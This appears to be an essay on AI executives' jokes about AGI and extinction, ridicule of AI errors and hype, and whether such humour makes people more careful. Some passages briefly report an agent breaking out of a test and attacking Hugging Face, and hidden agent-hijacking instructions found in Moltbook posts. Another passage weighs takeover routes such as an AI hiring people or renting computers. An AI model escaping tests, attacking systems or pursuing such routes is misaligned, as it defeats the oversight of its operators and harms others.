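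The longest-running example began in 2017, when researchers at Facebook trained chatbots to bargain over books, hats and balls, and the bots drifted into a shorthand that looked like gibberish. The researchers only changed the settings, because they wanted bots that could negotiate with people, but newspapers reported that Facebook had shut the bots down in alarm. Although the correction had been available for years, journalists wrote much the same story about Moltbook in 2026. Dhruv Batra, who worked on the original experiment, told Kahn that the Moltbook agents had no doubt learned from the old coverage as well, and called the result "an echo of an echo of an echo".

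Corrections can also go too far. Schneier on Security's *On Moltbook* (2026) quotes an industry expert who said that on Moltbook "nothing happens without explicit human direction". Li's figures don't support such a broad claim, because about one account in seven posted as regularly as an unattended program would. The site had real dangers too. Wiz found 1.5 million exposed access keys, and another analysis found hidden instructions to hijack agents in 2.6 per cent of posts. Kahn adds that agents which learn by trial and error have developed private codes in several experiments. Someone who remembers only that the secret language was fake may dismiss the next report of one, even if it is true.

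Altman's joke carries a similar risk, because anyone who felt fooled in 2023 has a reason to doubt his next informal remark, even if it is a warning. The Algorithmic Bridge expected him to announce AGI in earnest one day, at a time when outsiders would have no way to check. Few people would dismiss a formal announcement with a technical report simply because he had joked before, since it would look very different from a comment on Reddit.

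## What do AI executives gain when they joke about AGI or extinction?

Sam Altman's 2023 Reddit comment about AGI annoyed and worried some readers, but he and his colleagues at OpenAI kept making similar remarks. One explanation is that a joke lets an executive hint at a claim without being held responsible for it. Psychologists have a theory of when hinting benefits the speaker, and it fits some of these remarks much better than others.

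### Great companies in the meantime

In June 2015, when Altman ran the startup investor Y Combinator and OpenAI did not yet exist, Airbnb executive Mike Curtis interviewed him on stage at Airbnb's Open Air conference. "AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world," Altman said, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies." *The head of Silicon Valley's most important startup farm* (Weinberger, 2015) listed this among Altman's best thoughts of the day. TechRadar's *AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world* gives a more hesitant version, in which AI will "sort of" end the world, and says that Altman was joking.

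Altman was also serious about the danger. In the same interview, he said that if he were President Obama he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety, and that he had recently invested in a company doing safety research. That February, he had written on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" (quoted in Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*).

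People have disagreed since 2015 about whether Altman's conference remark was a joke. *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015), an article for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, treated it as frank concern. *Sam Altman, the man behind ChatGPT, is increasingly alarmed* (Shin, 2023) called it "at least partially in jest". The business news site Capital Brief was still unsure in 2026 and wrote, "If he was joking, it was ill-advised." Listeners in 2015 could take the remark as a warning or as a compliment to start-ups, and Altman didn't have to say which he meant.

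### "Twitter hype"

At the start of 2025, Altman posted "near the singularity; unclear which side" on X. The singularity is the supposed point when AI overtakes people and progress becomes impossible to predict. On 3 January, Stephen McAleer, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he "kinda" missed doing AI research "back when we didn't know how to create superintelligence", meaning AI smarter than people. Two days later, Altman said on his blog that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI (VentureBeat, 2025).

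The blog post was a plain claim, but McAleer's post could have been a disclosure, a joke about nostalgia or both. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman tells followers to "chill and cut expectations 100x"* (2025) took it to suggest that the company had at least found a clear path to superintelligence. Some fans concluded from such teasers that OpenAI had already built AGI in secret. The writer Gwern Branwen added to the rumour with a theory about why the staff had become "weirdly, almost euphorically, optimistic on Twitter". He thought their new reasoning models might be producing the data to train even better ones.

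On 17 January Noam Brown, another OpenAI researcher, complained of "lots of vague AI hype" and said that the company had not yet achieved superintelligence. Three days later Altman wrote that "twitter hype is out of control again", denied that OpenAI had built AGI, and told people to cut their expectations "100x". He blamed Twitter (now X), but much of the material had come from OpenAI's own staff, who, according to Nolan, were trying to promote the reasoning models. Windows Central's *Sam Altman dismisses AGI deployment rumors as "Twitter hype"* (2025) reported that X users quickly reminded him of his six words about the singularity.

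### "Spiritual" claims in 2026

Altman's remarks in 2026 are harder to classify. He told Richard Nieva, who profiled him for that year's February/March issue of Forbes, that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later he said he had meant this "as a spiritual statement, not a literal one", and that AGI would still take "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs". *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* reprints the passage about breakthroughs in a somewhat amused tone.

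On 3 September Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters before the launch of GPT-6 Astra that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", and he closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Siegler (2026) concludes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that AGI has become a marketing term.

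Neither remark is quite a joke, but calling a claim "spiritual" lets a speaker withdraw it without admitting a mistake, as "just memeing" did in 2023.

### When does hinting pay?

Plausible deniability means being able to deny having meant a remark because it could have been a joke. Pinker, Nowak and Lee (2008), in *The logic of indirect speech*, explain the general idea with a driver who has run a red light and would rather pay a bribe than a fine. The driver doesn't know whether the police officer is honest. If the driver openly offers $50, a corrupt officer will accept it, but an honest officer will arrest the driver. If the driver only wonders aloud whether they could settle the matter on the spot, a corrupt officer will still take the bribe. An honest officer will understand the hint but can't prove it in court, so will only write the ticket.

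Hinting helps the driver because a corrupt officer can act on a suspicion, while an honest one needs proof. Pinker and colleagues also calculated that hinting is never the best choice if both kinds of officer are equally likely to act on a remark and that likelihood rises steadily as the remark gets more direct. In that case, the driver should make a blunt offer if few officers are honest and say nothing if many are.

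In *Rationales for Indirect Speech*, Lee and Pinker (2010) tested part of the theory by asking people what fictional characters would probably say. When a character wanted a bigger favour, or had to ask a boss or a near-stranger, people expected more politeness but not more hinting. They expected hints when the speaker couldn't tell whether the listener would welcome the request, as with a bribe or a sexual advance.

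An executive who announces AGI also faces a divided audience. Investors and fans may welcome the claim, while critics and regulators may punish it as hype or as an admission of recklessness. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60 per cent of listeners welcome it and 40 per cent punish it. A plain claim gains the executive 10 points from each friendly listener and loses 20 from each hostile one. A joke gains 6 from each friendly listener, because some of them doubt that the executive means it, and loses 2 from each hostile one, because critics look humourless when they attack a joke. On average, the plain claim loses the executive 2 points per listener, while the joke gains 2.8.

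| What the executive does | From friendly listeners | From hostile listeners | Average per listener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a plain claim | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.4 × −20 = −8 | −2 |
| Makes a joke of it | 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 | 0.4 × −2 = −0.8 | 2.8 |
| Says nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The joke does best when between about 18 and 75 per cent of listeners are hostile. Below that range the plain claim does better, and above it silence does. The joke also loses its advantage if critics stop treating it as a joke. With 40 per cent of listeners hostile, it is no better than silence once each hostile listener takes off 9 points, which is less than half the penalty for a plain claim.

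The same numbers reproduce the result about the two officers. If friendly listeners took the joke as a real claim 60 per cent of the time and hostile ones only 10 per cent, the gain would be 6 out of 10 and the loss 2 out of 20. If both groups took it as a real claim 60 per cent of the time, the joke would yield 3.6 − 4.8 = −1.2, and silence would be better.

Something like this may have happened to Altman's 2015 remark. Pinker and colleagues point out that people can interpret a hint only in context, whereas a plain statement keeps its meaning when repeated. The audience at the Airbnb conference heard Altman's tone and his comments on safety, but most later readers have seen only the one sentence. Capital Brief is unsure whether he was joking, but still quotes it as an example of Altman being "especially candid".

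Pinker and colleagues argue that a denial can be useful even if it convinces no one. People treat a plain statement as certain, whereas even a small doubt about what someone meant can let everybody carry on as before. But some denials are far more credible than others, according to *Communication and deniability*, a paper on how audiences react to them. Altman's explanation that he was "just memeing" was fairly credible, since he was repeating a line from a known rumour. His explanation that "we basically have built AGI" was a "spiritual statement" is less credible, because nothing about the line sounds spiritual.

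### Other reasons to joke

Deniability is a poor explanation of Altman's 2015 remark, because he had already written plainly, in a blog post under his own name, that AI might end the world. Executives may make such remarks for publicity, out of nervousness, as banter among colleagues or, in some cases, because they sincerely want to lower expectations.

Many researchers think executives gain publicity. Barfield (2025) reported in *Startups and academics clash* that they saw company leaders' predictions of AGI as marketing spin. If they are right, teasing remarks should cluster around product launches and funding rounds. Brockman's remark came at a launch, and the posts of January 2025 came a few weeks after OpenAI announced its o3 model. But OpenAI announces things so often that almost any remark falls near an announcement, so a researcher would have to show that teasing remarks are more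 common in the weeks around announcements than in other weeks.

If executives joke because they are nervous, we would expect them to make the same jokes in private, where there is nobody to impress, and to joke more after an alarming test result than before a launch. Shin says that Altman often expresses real worry, which makes nervousness plausible in his case. Private jokes are hard to study, though lawsuits sometimes make private writing public. In May 2026, Brockman had to read entries from his diary to a jury in Elon Musk's case against OpenAI, according to press reports cited in the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026).

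McAleer's post seems most likely to be banter, since it sounds like a researcher complaining to other researchers. People who are only bantering will probably explain themselves quickly when strangers take them literally, because they gain nothing from the confusion, while people who want publicity have a reason to let the confusion continue for a while.

Altman's post of 20 January 2025 looks most like a real attempt to lower expectations, because it flatly denied the rumour. But it also promised "very cool stuff" and followed more than two weeks of teasing. Altman had a contractual reason for the denial too. Under OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI built AGI, so a careless announcement could have started a legal dispute.

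That agreement allows a rough test of the deniability explanation. Brockman said that by September 2026 AGI was no longer a contractual trigger. Claiming to have reached AGI therefore had fewer consequences, so if the explanation is right, executives should have started to speak more plainly. Brockman did welcome reporters to the AGI era, but he still wouldn't formally declare AGI. The models had also improved a great deal since January 2025, which could by itself explain bolder language.

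### What the audience loses

Neither Brown nor Altman cleared up what McAleer had meant. Their denials were compatible with the literal meaning of his post, because a company can know how to create superintelligence without having created it. Readers still couldn't tell whether a safety researcher at OpenAI believed the company knew how to create it.

Anyone who disputes a joke about AGI can expect to hear that it was only a joke. A few weeks earlier, another OpenAI employee had said that the company had already achieved AGI. Critics could dispute his definition, "better than most humans at most tasks", and his reasons, both of which Windows Central quotes.

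Constant teasing also makes each teaser less informative. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company has a 5 per cent chance of a major breakthrough in any month, and that its staff post teasers in 80 per cent of months with a breakthrough. If they also posted teasers in 5 per cent of other months, an outsider who saw one could raise their estimate of the chance of a breakthrough that month to about 46 per cent. If they posted teasers in 60 per cent of other months, the estimate would rise to less than 7 per cent, and outsiders could reasonably ignore the teaser.

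In July 2026 Altman said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, treats this as his sincere view, and Zahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, reports it as a claim that AI could now improve itself. Yet the remark is hardly more specific than the six-word post of eighteen months earlier. The week before the interview came out, an agent running on OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, some people called even that a marketing stunt. The attack was real, but people who have seen OpenAI tease its followers for years have some reason to be suspicious.

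### Investors and courts

Microsoft had more to lose than most from a confusing remark about AGI, but it did not rely on executives' posts to learn when AGI had arrived. Its deal with OpenAI tied the milestone to a system that could generate up to $100 billion in profit, according to Windows Central. Smaller investors have no such contract and may take more notice of an executive's hints, but it would be hard to separate a joke's effect on a company's value from the effect of a product launch at the same time.

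No court appears to have ruled that a joke about AGI or extinction was a statement of fact. The nearest case is Florida's lawsuit of 1 June 2026, which accuses OpenAI and Altman of aggressively marketing ChatGPT while concealing serious risks (Associated Press, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*, 2026). The complaint takes some casual language literally, listing Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" among the claims that it says led people to trust an unreliable product.

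The complaint quotes Altman's serious blog post of February 2015 to show that he knew AI might cause extinction. In the post, he explained how a machine with some unrelated goal might wipe people out. This is much better evidence than the joke he made that June, because he can't claim he was joking. But a lawyer could still cite the joke, since Altman could hardly have joked about AI ending the world without having thought of it.

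## Does laughing at AI's mistakes make people more careful?

When an executive jokes about AGI, the public has to guess what the executive means. Jokes about a chatbot's mistakes are easier to follow because anyone can recognise a mistake like confusing the cartoon ogre Shrek with the Mona Lisa. Three ethnographers in Belgrade argue that such jokes are a better warning about AI than talk of extinction. In one experiment, people became a little more careful after watching an AI tool fail, but nobody seems to have tested whether laughing at the failures has the same effect.

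### Fifty funny mistakes

Trifunović, Mandić and Baković (2026) collected jokes and stories about AI errors from 2024 and 2025 for their Serbian-language paper, *From Apocalyptic Threat to Object of Mockery*. They looked on Facebook and Instagram and searched Google for phrases such as "AI fails", which led them to popular lists of the funniest mistakes. The lists contained more than a hundred examples, but only about fifty were distinct.

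Some of the jokes mock AI's errors, such as ChatGPT's confusion over Shrek or AI pictures of hands with six fingers. In others, people bait a chatbot into making a mistake. One popular Serbian example uses a song by Ana Bekuta about someone who wandered all night "pa se napio" ("and got drunk"). Moving the spaces turns this into "pas Enapio" ("the dog Enapio"). When a user asked ChatGPT what breed the dog was, it replied that Enapio was a mongrel and that Bekuta had chosen the name.

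The remaining jokes mock people and organisations that relied on AI. A lawyer cited precedents that ChatGPT had invented, and the court dismissed the case. Two American newspapers printed a summer reading list that recommended books that did not exist. A chatbot for New York business owners said they could serve food that rodents had nibbled.

Trifunović and colleagues consider this kind of ridicule an efficient way to control risk because the jokes spread quickly, come from people who have used the tools, and concern harms that already happen. They think warnings of an apocalypse have worked less well. Their example is the 2025 AI summit in Paris, whose head dismissed such risks as science fiction and which then gave little attention to other safety questions. They also cite an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi in which people worried more about AI's immediate harms than about extinction.

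Their method guarantees part of this conclusion. They looked for serious texts about the apocalypse and funny texts about errors, so the funny ones were bound to deal with more immediate risks. A search for jokes about extinction might have found The Babylon Bee's press conference, and a search for serious texts about errors would have found news reports on the same invented precedents. It would be fairer to compare a joke about those precedents with a news report about them.

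The jokes can also support the opposite conclusion. One list in the collection offers 28 mistakes that "prove we're safe from robot overlords (for now)". Someone who takes that seriously will worry less about AI and may not use it any more carefully.

### Monsters and clowns

Trifunović and colleagues use a theory by the philosopher Noël Carroll to explain how AI can be both frightening and funny. In *Horror and comedy*, Carroll (2020) describes monsters as dangerous and also disgusting, because they mix things that people normally keep apart. A zombie is both living and dead, and a werewolf is both human and animal. Comedy also depends on things that don't fit together, but it works only if the audience isn't anxious. A harmless monster can therefore be funny, while a clown with sharp teeth and bad intentions belongs in a horror film. Carroll's best example is the actor Glenn Strange, who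 played Frankenstein's monster in a horror film in 1944 and in a comedy in 1948, with the same make-up and the same walk.

AI also mixes categories, since it is a machine that seems to have a mind. It frightens people who expect it to seize control, but when it mistakes Shrek for the Mona Lisa, it seems clownish rather than threatening. Trifunović and colleagues argue that people can become afraid again just as easily by considering what would happen if society relied on such a machine. They think this fear is justified and could lead people to use AI more cautiously and demand better regulation.

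Carroll's theory explains how fear turns into laughter much better than how laughter turns back into fear. The story of the lawyer already includes the danger, because someone's case suffered, but readers of the joke about the dog Enapio would have to supply it themselves, perhaps by imagining asking the same chatbot about a medicine. Some will do that, but others will laugh and keep scrolling. Like the theory of harmless violations, Carroll's theory gives the trivialisation argument some support.

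### How a joke became search advice

In May 2024 Google began showing AI Overviews, which are AI-written summaries above its search results, to everyone in the United States. Users soon found that the summaries presented people's jokes as real advice, such as eating at least one small rock a day and using glue to stop cheese sliding off pizza.

The Onion had published the rock advice in 2021 as satire, and ResFrac, a company that makes geological software, had republished the article on its website. Hardly anyone had asked Google how many rocks to eat, so the web had almost no serious answers to the question. Google's explanation of the error, *AI Overviews*, calls this a "data void". The system finds web pages that match a question and summarises them, and one of the few matches was ResFrac's copy. According to The Journal (2024), the answer credited geologists at the University of California,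 Berkeley, and suggested hiding rocks in ice cream. The glue advice came from an eleven-year-old comment on Reddit.

This was context collapse in which a program did the reposting. Readers of The Onion know from its name that they are reading satire, but ResFrac's copy appeared among material about real geology. Google's summary then dropped the remaining signs that it was a joke.

Some of the mockery relied on fake screenshots. Google said that people had faked a large number of them, including some that showed dangerous advice about smoking while pregnant. Platformer's *Google's AI search setback* confirmed that the rock answer was real but agreed that many of the most viral screenshots were fake. So some of the AI errors that people learned about from these jokes never happened.

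Ridicule of AI Overviews put pressure on Google. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) wrote in *Some goofy results from ‘AI Overviews’ in Google Search* that he had heard AI companies privately use the term "screenshot attacks" for bugs whose biggest risk is an embarrassing screenshot. Google soon announced more than a dozen technical changes, including limits on the use of satire and forum advice in the feature's answers. This is fairly good evidence that laughing at AI's mistakes can make a company more careful, though critical news coverage probably contributed too.

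The changes did not solve the problem. In April 2025, Silicon UK's *Google AI Presents April Fool’s Joke As True* reported that AI Overviews had repeated as fact a journalist's invented story about a Welsh town with a world record for roundabouts. In June 2026, journalists found at least 20 cases in which the feature described monsters from the SCP Foundation, a collaborative horror-fiction site, as real. One is a toaster that makes people refer to it in the first person, and the AI summary was written as if it were the toaster, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI is confidently telling people that horror fan-fiction monsters are real* (2026).

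That August, the technology site TechSpot reported that opponents of Flock's licence-plate cameras had joked that the cameras were full of precious metal. Google's summary then stated that each one contained 1 to 5 grams of gold and up to 23 pounds of copper, although a camera weighs three pounds. After people reported the error, the summary began to say that such claims were false. Google says it fixes whole classes of error instead of single answers, but new jokes have kept getting through.

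### Who would eat a rock?

People who ask a search engine how many rocks to eat already know the answer. Sarkar (2025), in *Gluing Pizza, Eating Rocks, and Counting Rs in Strawberry*, argues that they want something funny to share and that a sensible reply would disappoint them. In that sense, the stupid answer is the correct one. People also liked to ask chatbots how many Rs are in "strawberry", though they could count the letters themselves. Chatbots often said two instead of three, because language models process text in chunks and don't see each letter separately.

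According to Sarkar, the joke works only if people imagine a naive user who would believe the answer. Sarkar speculates that this user is partly a side of themselves that they are keeping at a distance. If so, laughing may reassure people that they would never be fooled, rather than make them more careful. Adults are more likely to believe a wrong dose or tax deadline than advice to eat rocks, but people rarely share such plausible errors for fun. The Next Web cites an estimate that AI Overviews are about 91 per cent accurate. If errors occur independently at that rate, a person who reads ten overviews has about a 61 per cent chance of seeing at least one wrong answer, which will probably look as sensible as the rest.

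Sarkar wants researchers to stop using stupid answers as examples of AI failure. These examples take up space in papers and talks that could be used to discuss real harms, and can make those harms look frivolous by association. They also make it easy to dismiss people's worries about their jobs, since a machine that can't spell "strawberry" hardly seems a threat.

Sarkar's objection seems to contradict Trifunović and colleagues, but the two papers are partly about different jokes. The objection applies to jokes about questions that nobody needed answered, including the one about the dog Enapio. The lawyer did need precedents, so mocking him can still warn other lawyers. Sarkar's paper is a humanistic essay, and Trifunović and colleagues analysed only the jokes, so neither paper measures what audiences did afterwards.

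### What people do after seeing errors

The closest test is an experiment by Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid real money for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it produced the right diagram. The table compares their average bids with what that chance would be worth if the tool kept failing at the same rate.

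| Failures in ten attempts | Value of the chance | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 cents | 27 cents |
| 3 | 35 cents | 24 cents |
| 5 | 25 cents | 21 cents |

People who saw more failures bid less, so seeing errors did make them more careful, but their bids fell by only 6 cents while the value fell by 20. Participants had to write the instructions for the tool themselves, and doubts about their own ability may explain why even those who saw one failure bid so little.

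Anthis and colleagues also expected failures on easy diagrams to discourage people more than failures on hard ones. The average bids were 23 and 25 cents, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Jokes about AI are nearly always about easy tasks, so this result is a reason to doubt that people learn more from a silly mistake than from an ordinary one. The experiment contained no jokes, though, and participants saw the tool's successes as well as its failures. A list of funny mistakes leaves out the successes, so its readers can't tell whether a chatbot fails once in ten attempts or once in a million.

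Being careful also takes more than trusting AI less, since someone who rejects every answer loses the true ones along with the false ones. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) collects people's accounts of meeting hallucinations, false statements that a language model makes up. About 31 per cent reported a significant loss of trust. More often, people kept a general confidence in AI but adjusted it to what was at stake, which is closer to caution. These accounts are self-reported and concern the errors themselves, not jokes about them.

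A 2026 hoax shows how a joke might encourage caution. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, wrote on his own website that he was the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists, citing a South Dakota contest that never took place. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google were repeating the claim. Germain explains in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that he chose something stupid to draw attention to a serious problem, which is that companies use the same trick to promote health products and financial services. He advises people to find the original source for questions about their health or money.

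Unlike the rock joke, Germain's came with a plausible danger and advice on what to do about it, though nobody has measured how many readers followed it. The publicity may also have strengthened the false claim. When a Business Insider reporter tried to take the title with an article of her own, the AI still named Germain. He thinks this was partly because his BBC article had repeated the claim, even though it called the claim untrue.

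Mockery hasn't stopped people from seeing AI Overviews. The feature had more than two billion monthly users by July 2025, according to The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026). Google shows the summaries whether or not users ask for them, so the figure is a poor measure of how much people trust them.

### Jokes that go out of date

Companies often fix the errors that people mock, but the jokes keep circulating. Anyone who still judges AI by whether it can count the Rs in "strawberry" is judging models from 2024. By October of that year, Sarkar's examples already included a post about a model that could count them, with a caption joking that AGI had been achieved.

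In April 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, complained that many people had tried a free chatbot, laughed at its silly mistakes and formed an outdated opinion of AI, while professionals were using paid models that could restructure entire programs on their own (The Decoder, *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*). Some of the funniest videos showed ChatGPT's voice mode, which ran on a much older and weaker model than most people assumed (Willison, 2026). Karpathy was going by what he saw online, not by a survey, so it is unclear how common this outdated opinion is.

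One question in those videos was whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. The answer is to drive, since the car has to be there, but chatbots often recommended walking because the distance was short. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* describes sceptics who took this as confirmation that AI isn't so intelligent after all.

They were right that the failure was common. Opper's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* found that only 11 of the 53 answered correctly on a single attempt, and only five, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, did so ten times out of ten. Dubach reports in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* that Karpathy later complained that its successor, Opus 4.7, had told him to walk, even though it could rework a program of a hundred thousand lines or find unknown security flaws. A person who had seen only the car wash joke would have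 good reason to double-check the model's everyday advice, but would not know that it could help someone break into a computer.

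## Can satire correct exaggerated predictions about AI?

Some critics of the AI industry use ridicule deliberately, hoping that people who have laughed at one exaggerated claim will be slower to believe the next. Some ridiculed claims were wrong, including a boast about mathematics that OpenAI staff soon deleted. But in July 2026 AI did hack into other people's computers, a possibility sceptics had joked about.

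### Ridicule as a method

Emily Bender described her and Alex Hanna's approach as "ridicule as praxis", or putting their criticism into practice through ridicule, in *About That 'Dangerous Capabilities' Fanfiction* (2024), an episode of their podcast. Bender and Hanna explain in *The AI Con* (2025) that the podcast grew out of a group chat in which researchers made fun of AI hype. A colleague suggested copying *Mystery Science Theater 3000*, a television show whose characters make terrible science fiction films enjoyable by heckling them. A few months later, Bender came across a blog post by a Google researcher that would take about an hour to read. Answering every paragraph in writing seemed exhausting, so she and Hanna mocked it on a livestream instead, which took three sessions.

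Critics of AI hype have practical reasons to use humour. In *Your Guides Through the Hellscape of AI Hype* (Hendrix, 2023), Bender cited a journalist's remark that nobody gets paid to combat AI hype, while lots of people get paid to produce it. Jokes keep unpaid critics going and give audiences a reason to sit through the checking of footnotes, which Bender and Hanna also do. Humour can also respond to claims that contain nothing to refute. In the same interview, Bender and Hanna mocked a social media post that proposed the equation E = mc² + AI as a guide to the future, and Hanna said there was nothing in it to deconstruct.

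There is little evidence that ridicule keeps technology companies' claims in check, although 404 Media's *Ridicule as Praxis* advertises an interview with Bender and Hanna about why it works. The clearest correction Hanna could point to in 2023 was small. *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper on GPT-4, had cited a racist letter on intelligence, and its lead author contacted them, mostly about removing the citation. Bender added that she had also complained about the citation on Twitter, so they couldn't credit the podcast. Two years later, Hanna told Hendrix (2025), in *Taking on the AI Con*, that educating the public had gone well but educating policymakers had been "really awful". Her evidence of success with the public was grateful comments from people who had chosen to listen and read.

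One of Bender and Hanna's favourite targets is p(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that AI will kill everyone. *The AI Con* opens at a Senate forum in late 2023, where Senator Chuck Schumer asked the guests for theirs and got answers from 0 to 90 per cent. Bender and Hanna call such estimates fantasy and contrast them with the case of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in front of his young daughters in 2020 because a facial recognition system had matched him to a thief. The spread of answers is a good reason to think that nobody knows how to calculate p(doom), but it does not support 0 any more than it supports 90. The book's cover gives "LOL" as the answer to whether AI will replace all our jobs, which is a less careful response.

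In *Debunking AI's "Existential Risk" with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor*, an episode of the comedian Adam Conover's Headgum podcast, two Princeton computer scientists present AI as a normal technology instead of a potential superintelligence. Conover's show gives the researchers an audience for their argument, which may be safer than relying on jokes both to attract listeners and to make the case.

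### A joke about regulation

Jokes leave out steps that an argument would have to include, and writing the steps down makes it easier to see which ones are weak. Daniel Solove, a law professor at George Washington University, published a set of satirical dialogues on 11 September 2026. In one of them, from Solove (2026), *The Absurd Discourse of AI*, technology companies announce that their AI might destroy humanity and that governments should regulate them. A few months later the AI is even more powerful, and the companies wonder who ever asked for regulation. As an argument, it runs roughly like this:

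1. The companies said that their AI might be catastrophic, and that this was a reason to regulate them.
2. Their AI has become more powerful, so the reason is now stronger.
3. The same companies now oppose regulation.
4. Therefore they didn't mean the warning, or they care more about something else.

Solove exaggerates in the third step by having all the companies say the same thing. Dario Amodei of Anthropic was calling for regulation that same month. A company can also support one law and oppose another without contradicting itself. But a reader can check the third step for each company by comparing what it has asked for in public with what it has lobbied against. A company whose lobbying contradicts its public requests needs to explain why, especially if the danger is real.

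Another of Solove's dialogues is weaker. In it, AI evangelists repeatedly announce over 55 years that the singularity is a few years away. The old forecasts did fail, and people who remember them have reason to be wary. But the last two forecasts in the dialogue date from five years ago and one year ago, which is too recent to count them as failures of the same kind.

### Overpopulation on Mars and Stephen Hawking's cat

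According to Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, said in 2015 that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He said both problems might become pressing in hundreds of years, but he didn't know how to work on either productively now, and he was more worried about machines displacing workers.

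By the following March, Ng had cut the comparison down to a single line, which Higginbotham (2016) quotes in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*. The line is funnier than the explanation, but people who hear only the line must assume for themselves that the danger is centuries away, that no useful work is possible yet, and that there will be time to start later. One commenter in the forum discussion *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* pointed out that Ng had left open whether the problem was worth working on even without a productive method. Overpopulation on Mars clearly isn't worth working on, so people who accept the comparison answer that question without discussing it.

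Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016) is the text of a comic talk that the web developer Maciej Cegłowski gave in Zagreb to attack Nick Bostrom's book of the same name. He first sets out the premises of Bostrom's argument quite fairly, including that minds far smarter than ours are possible and that an AI would keep redesigning itself at computer speed. Then he imagines a robot built to tell jokes, which improves itself over a weekend and on Monday is so funny that everyone who hears it dies laughing. Cegłowski openly calls this a caricature, meant to "vaccinate" the audience against Bostrom's argument.

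His best-known joke is about Stephen Hawking, who was one of the most brilliant people alive and still couldn't have talked his cat into a cat carrier. The argument behind it has these steps:

1. Hawking was far more intelligent than his cat.
2. He couldn't get the cat to do what he wanted by thinking or talking.
3. A superintelligent AI would be to people roughly what Hawking was to the cat.
4. The AI would have no body, so it would have to get its way by talking.
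5. Therefore it might not be able to make people do what it wanted.

The first two steps expose a real gap in some predictions of an AI takeover. Anyone who predicts a takeover should explain how an AI would get from being clever to being in control. The third and fourth steps only make an unfamiliar idea look silly. Unlike cats, people understand language, accept money and give in to blackmail. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) replies that an AI could get a cat into a carrier by hiring someone on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. An AI with an internet connection could also trade shares or rent computers without persuading anybody.

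Earlier in the talk, Cegłowski had considered what a superintelligence could do online, joking that it could "hack its way into anything it likes" and then crush everyone in arguments on message boards. The joke makes hacking, which is a serious possibility, sound as ridiculous as winning every argument on a message board.

Another of Cegłowski's jokes, one of his best against worrying about AI, has held up much better. He argued that people could never design a perfectly safe superintelligence at the first attempt, since we can't even build a secure webcam. MIRI, which wants people to take the danger seriously, agreed that this was a good reason not to try. People who can't secure a webcam may also fail to secure the computers on which they test AI, so the joke is at least as good a reason to worry about AI as it is a reason not to.

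### Does talk of extinction distract people from present harms?

Cegłowski's more serious complaint was that clever people were speculating about superintelligence and neglecting ordinary problems such as surveillance. Many critics have since made the same argument. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI already poses risks. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, says that constant attention to "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" has made matters worse.

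The complaint could be about what ordinary people worry about, or about what governments and funders spend their time and money on. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the part about ordinary people in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 British. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times, so that they differed in topic but not in style.

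Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely the harms were within ten years and how much impact they would have. The headlines about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If those headlines also distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how people who read the extinction headlines differed from the control group in these ratings.

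| Rating of present harms | First experiment (3,000 people) | Second (3,000) | Third (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | not measured | +0.12 |
| AI's capability, 1 to 10 | not measured | not measured | +0.14 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

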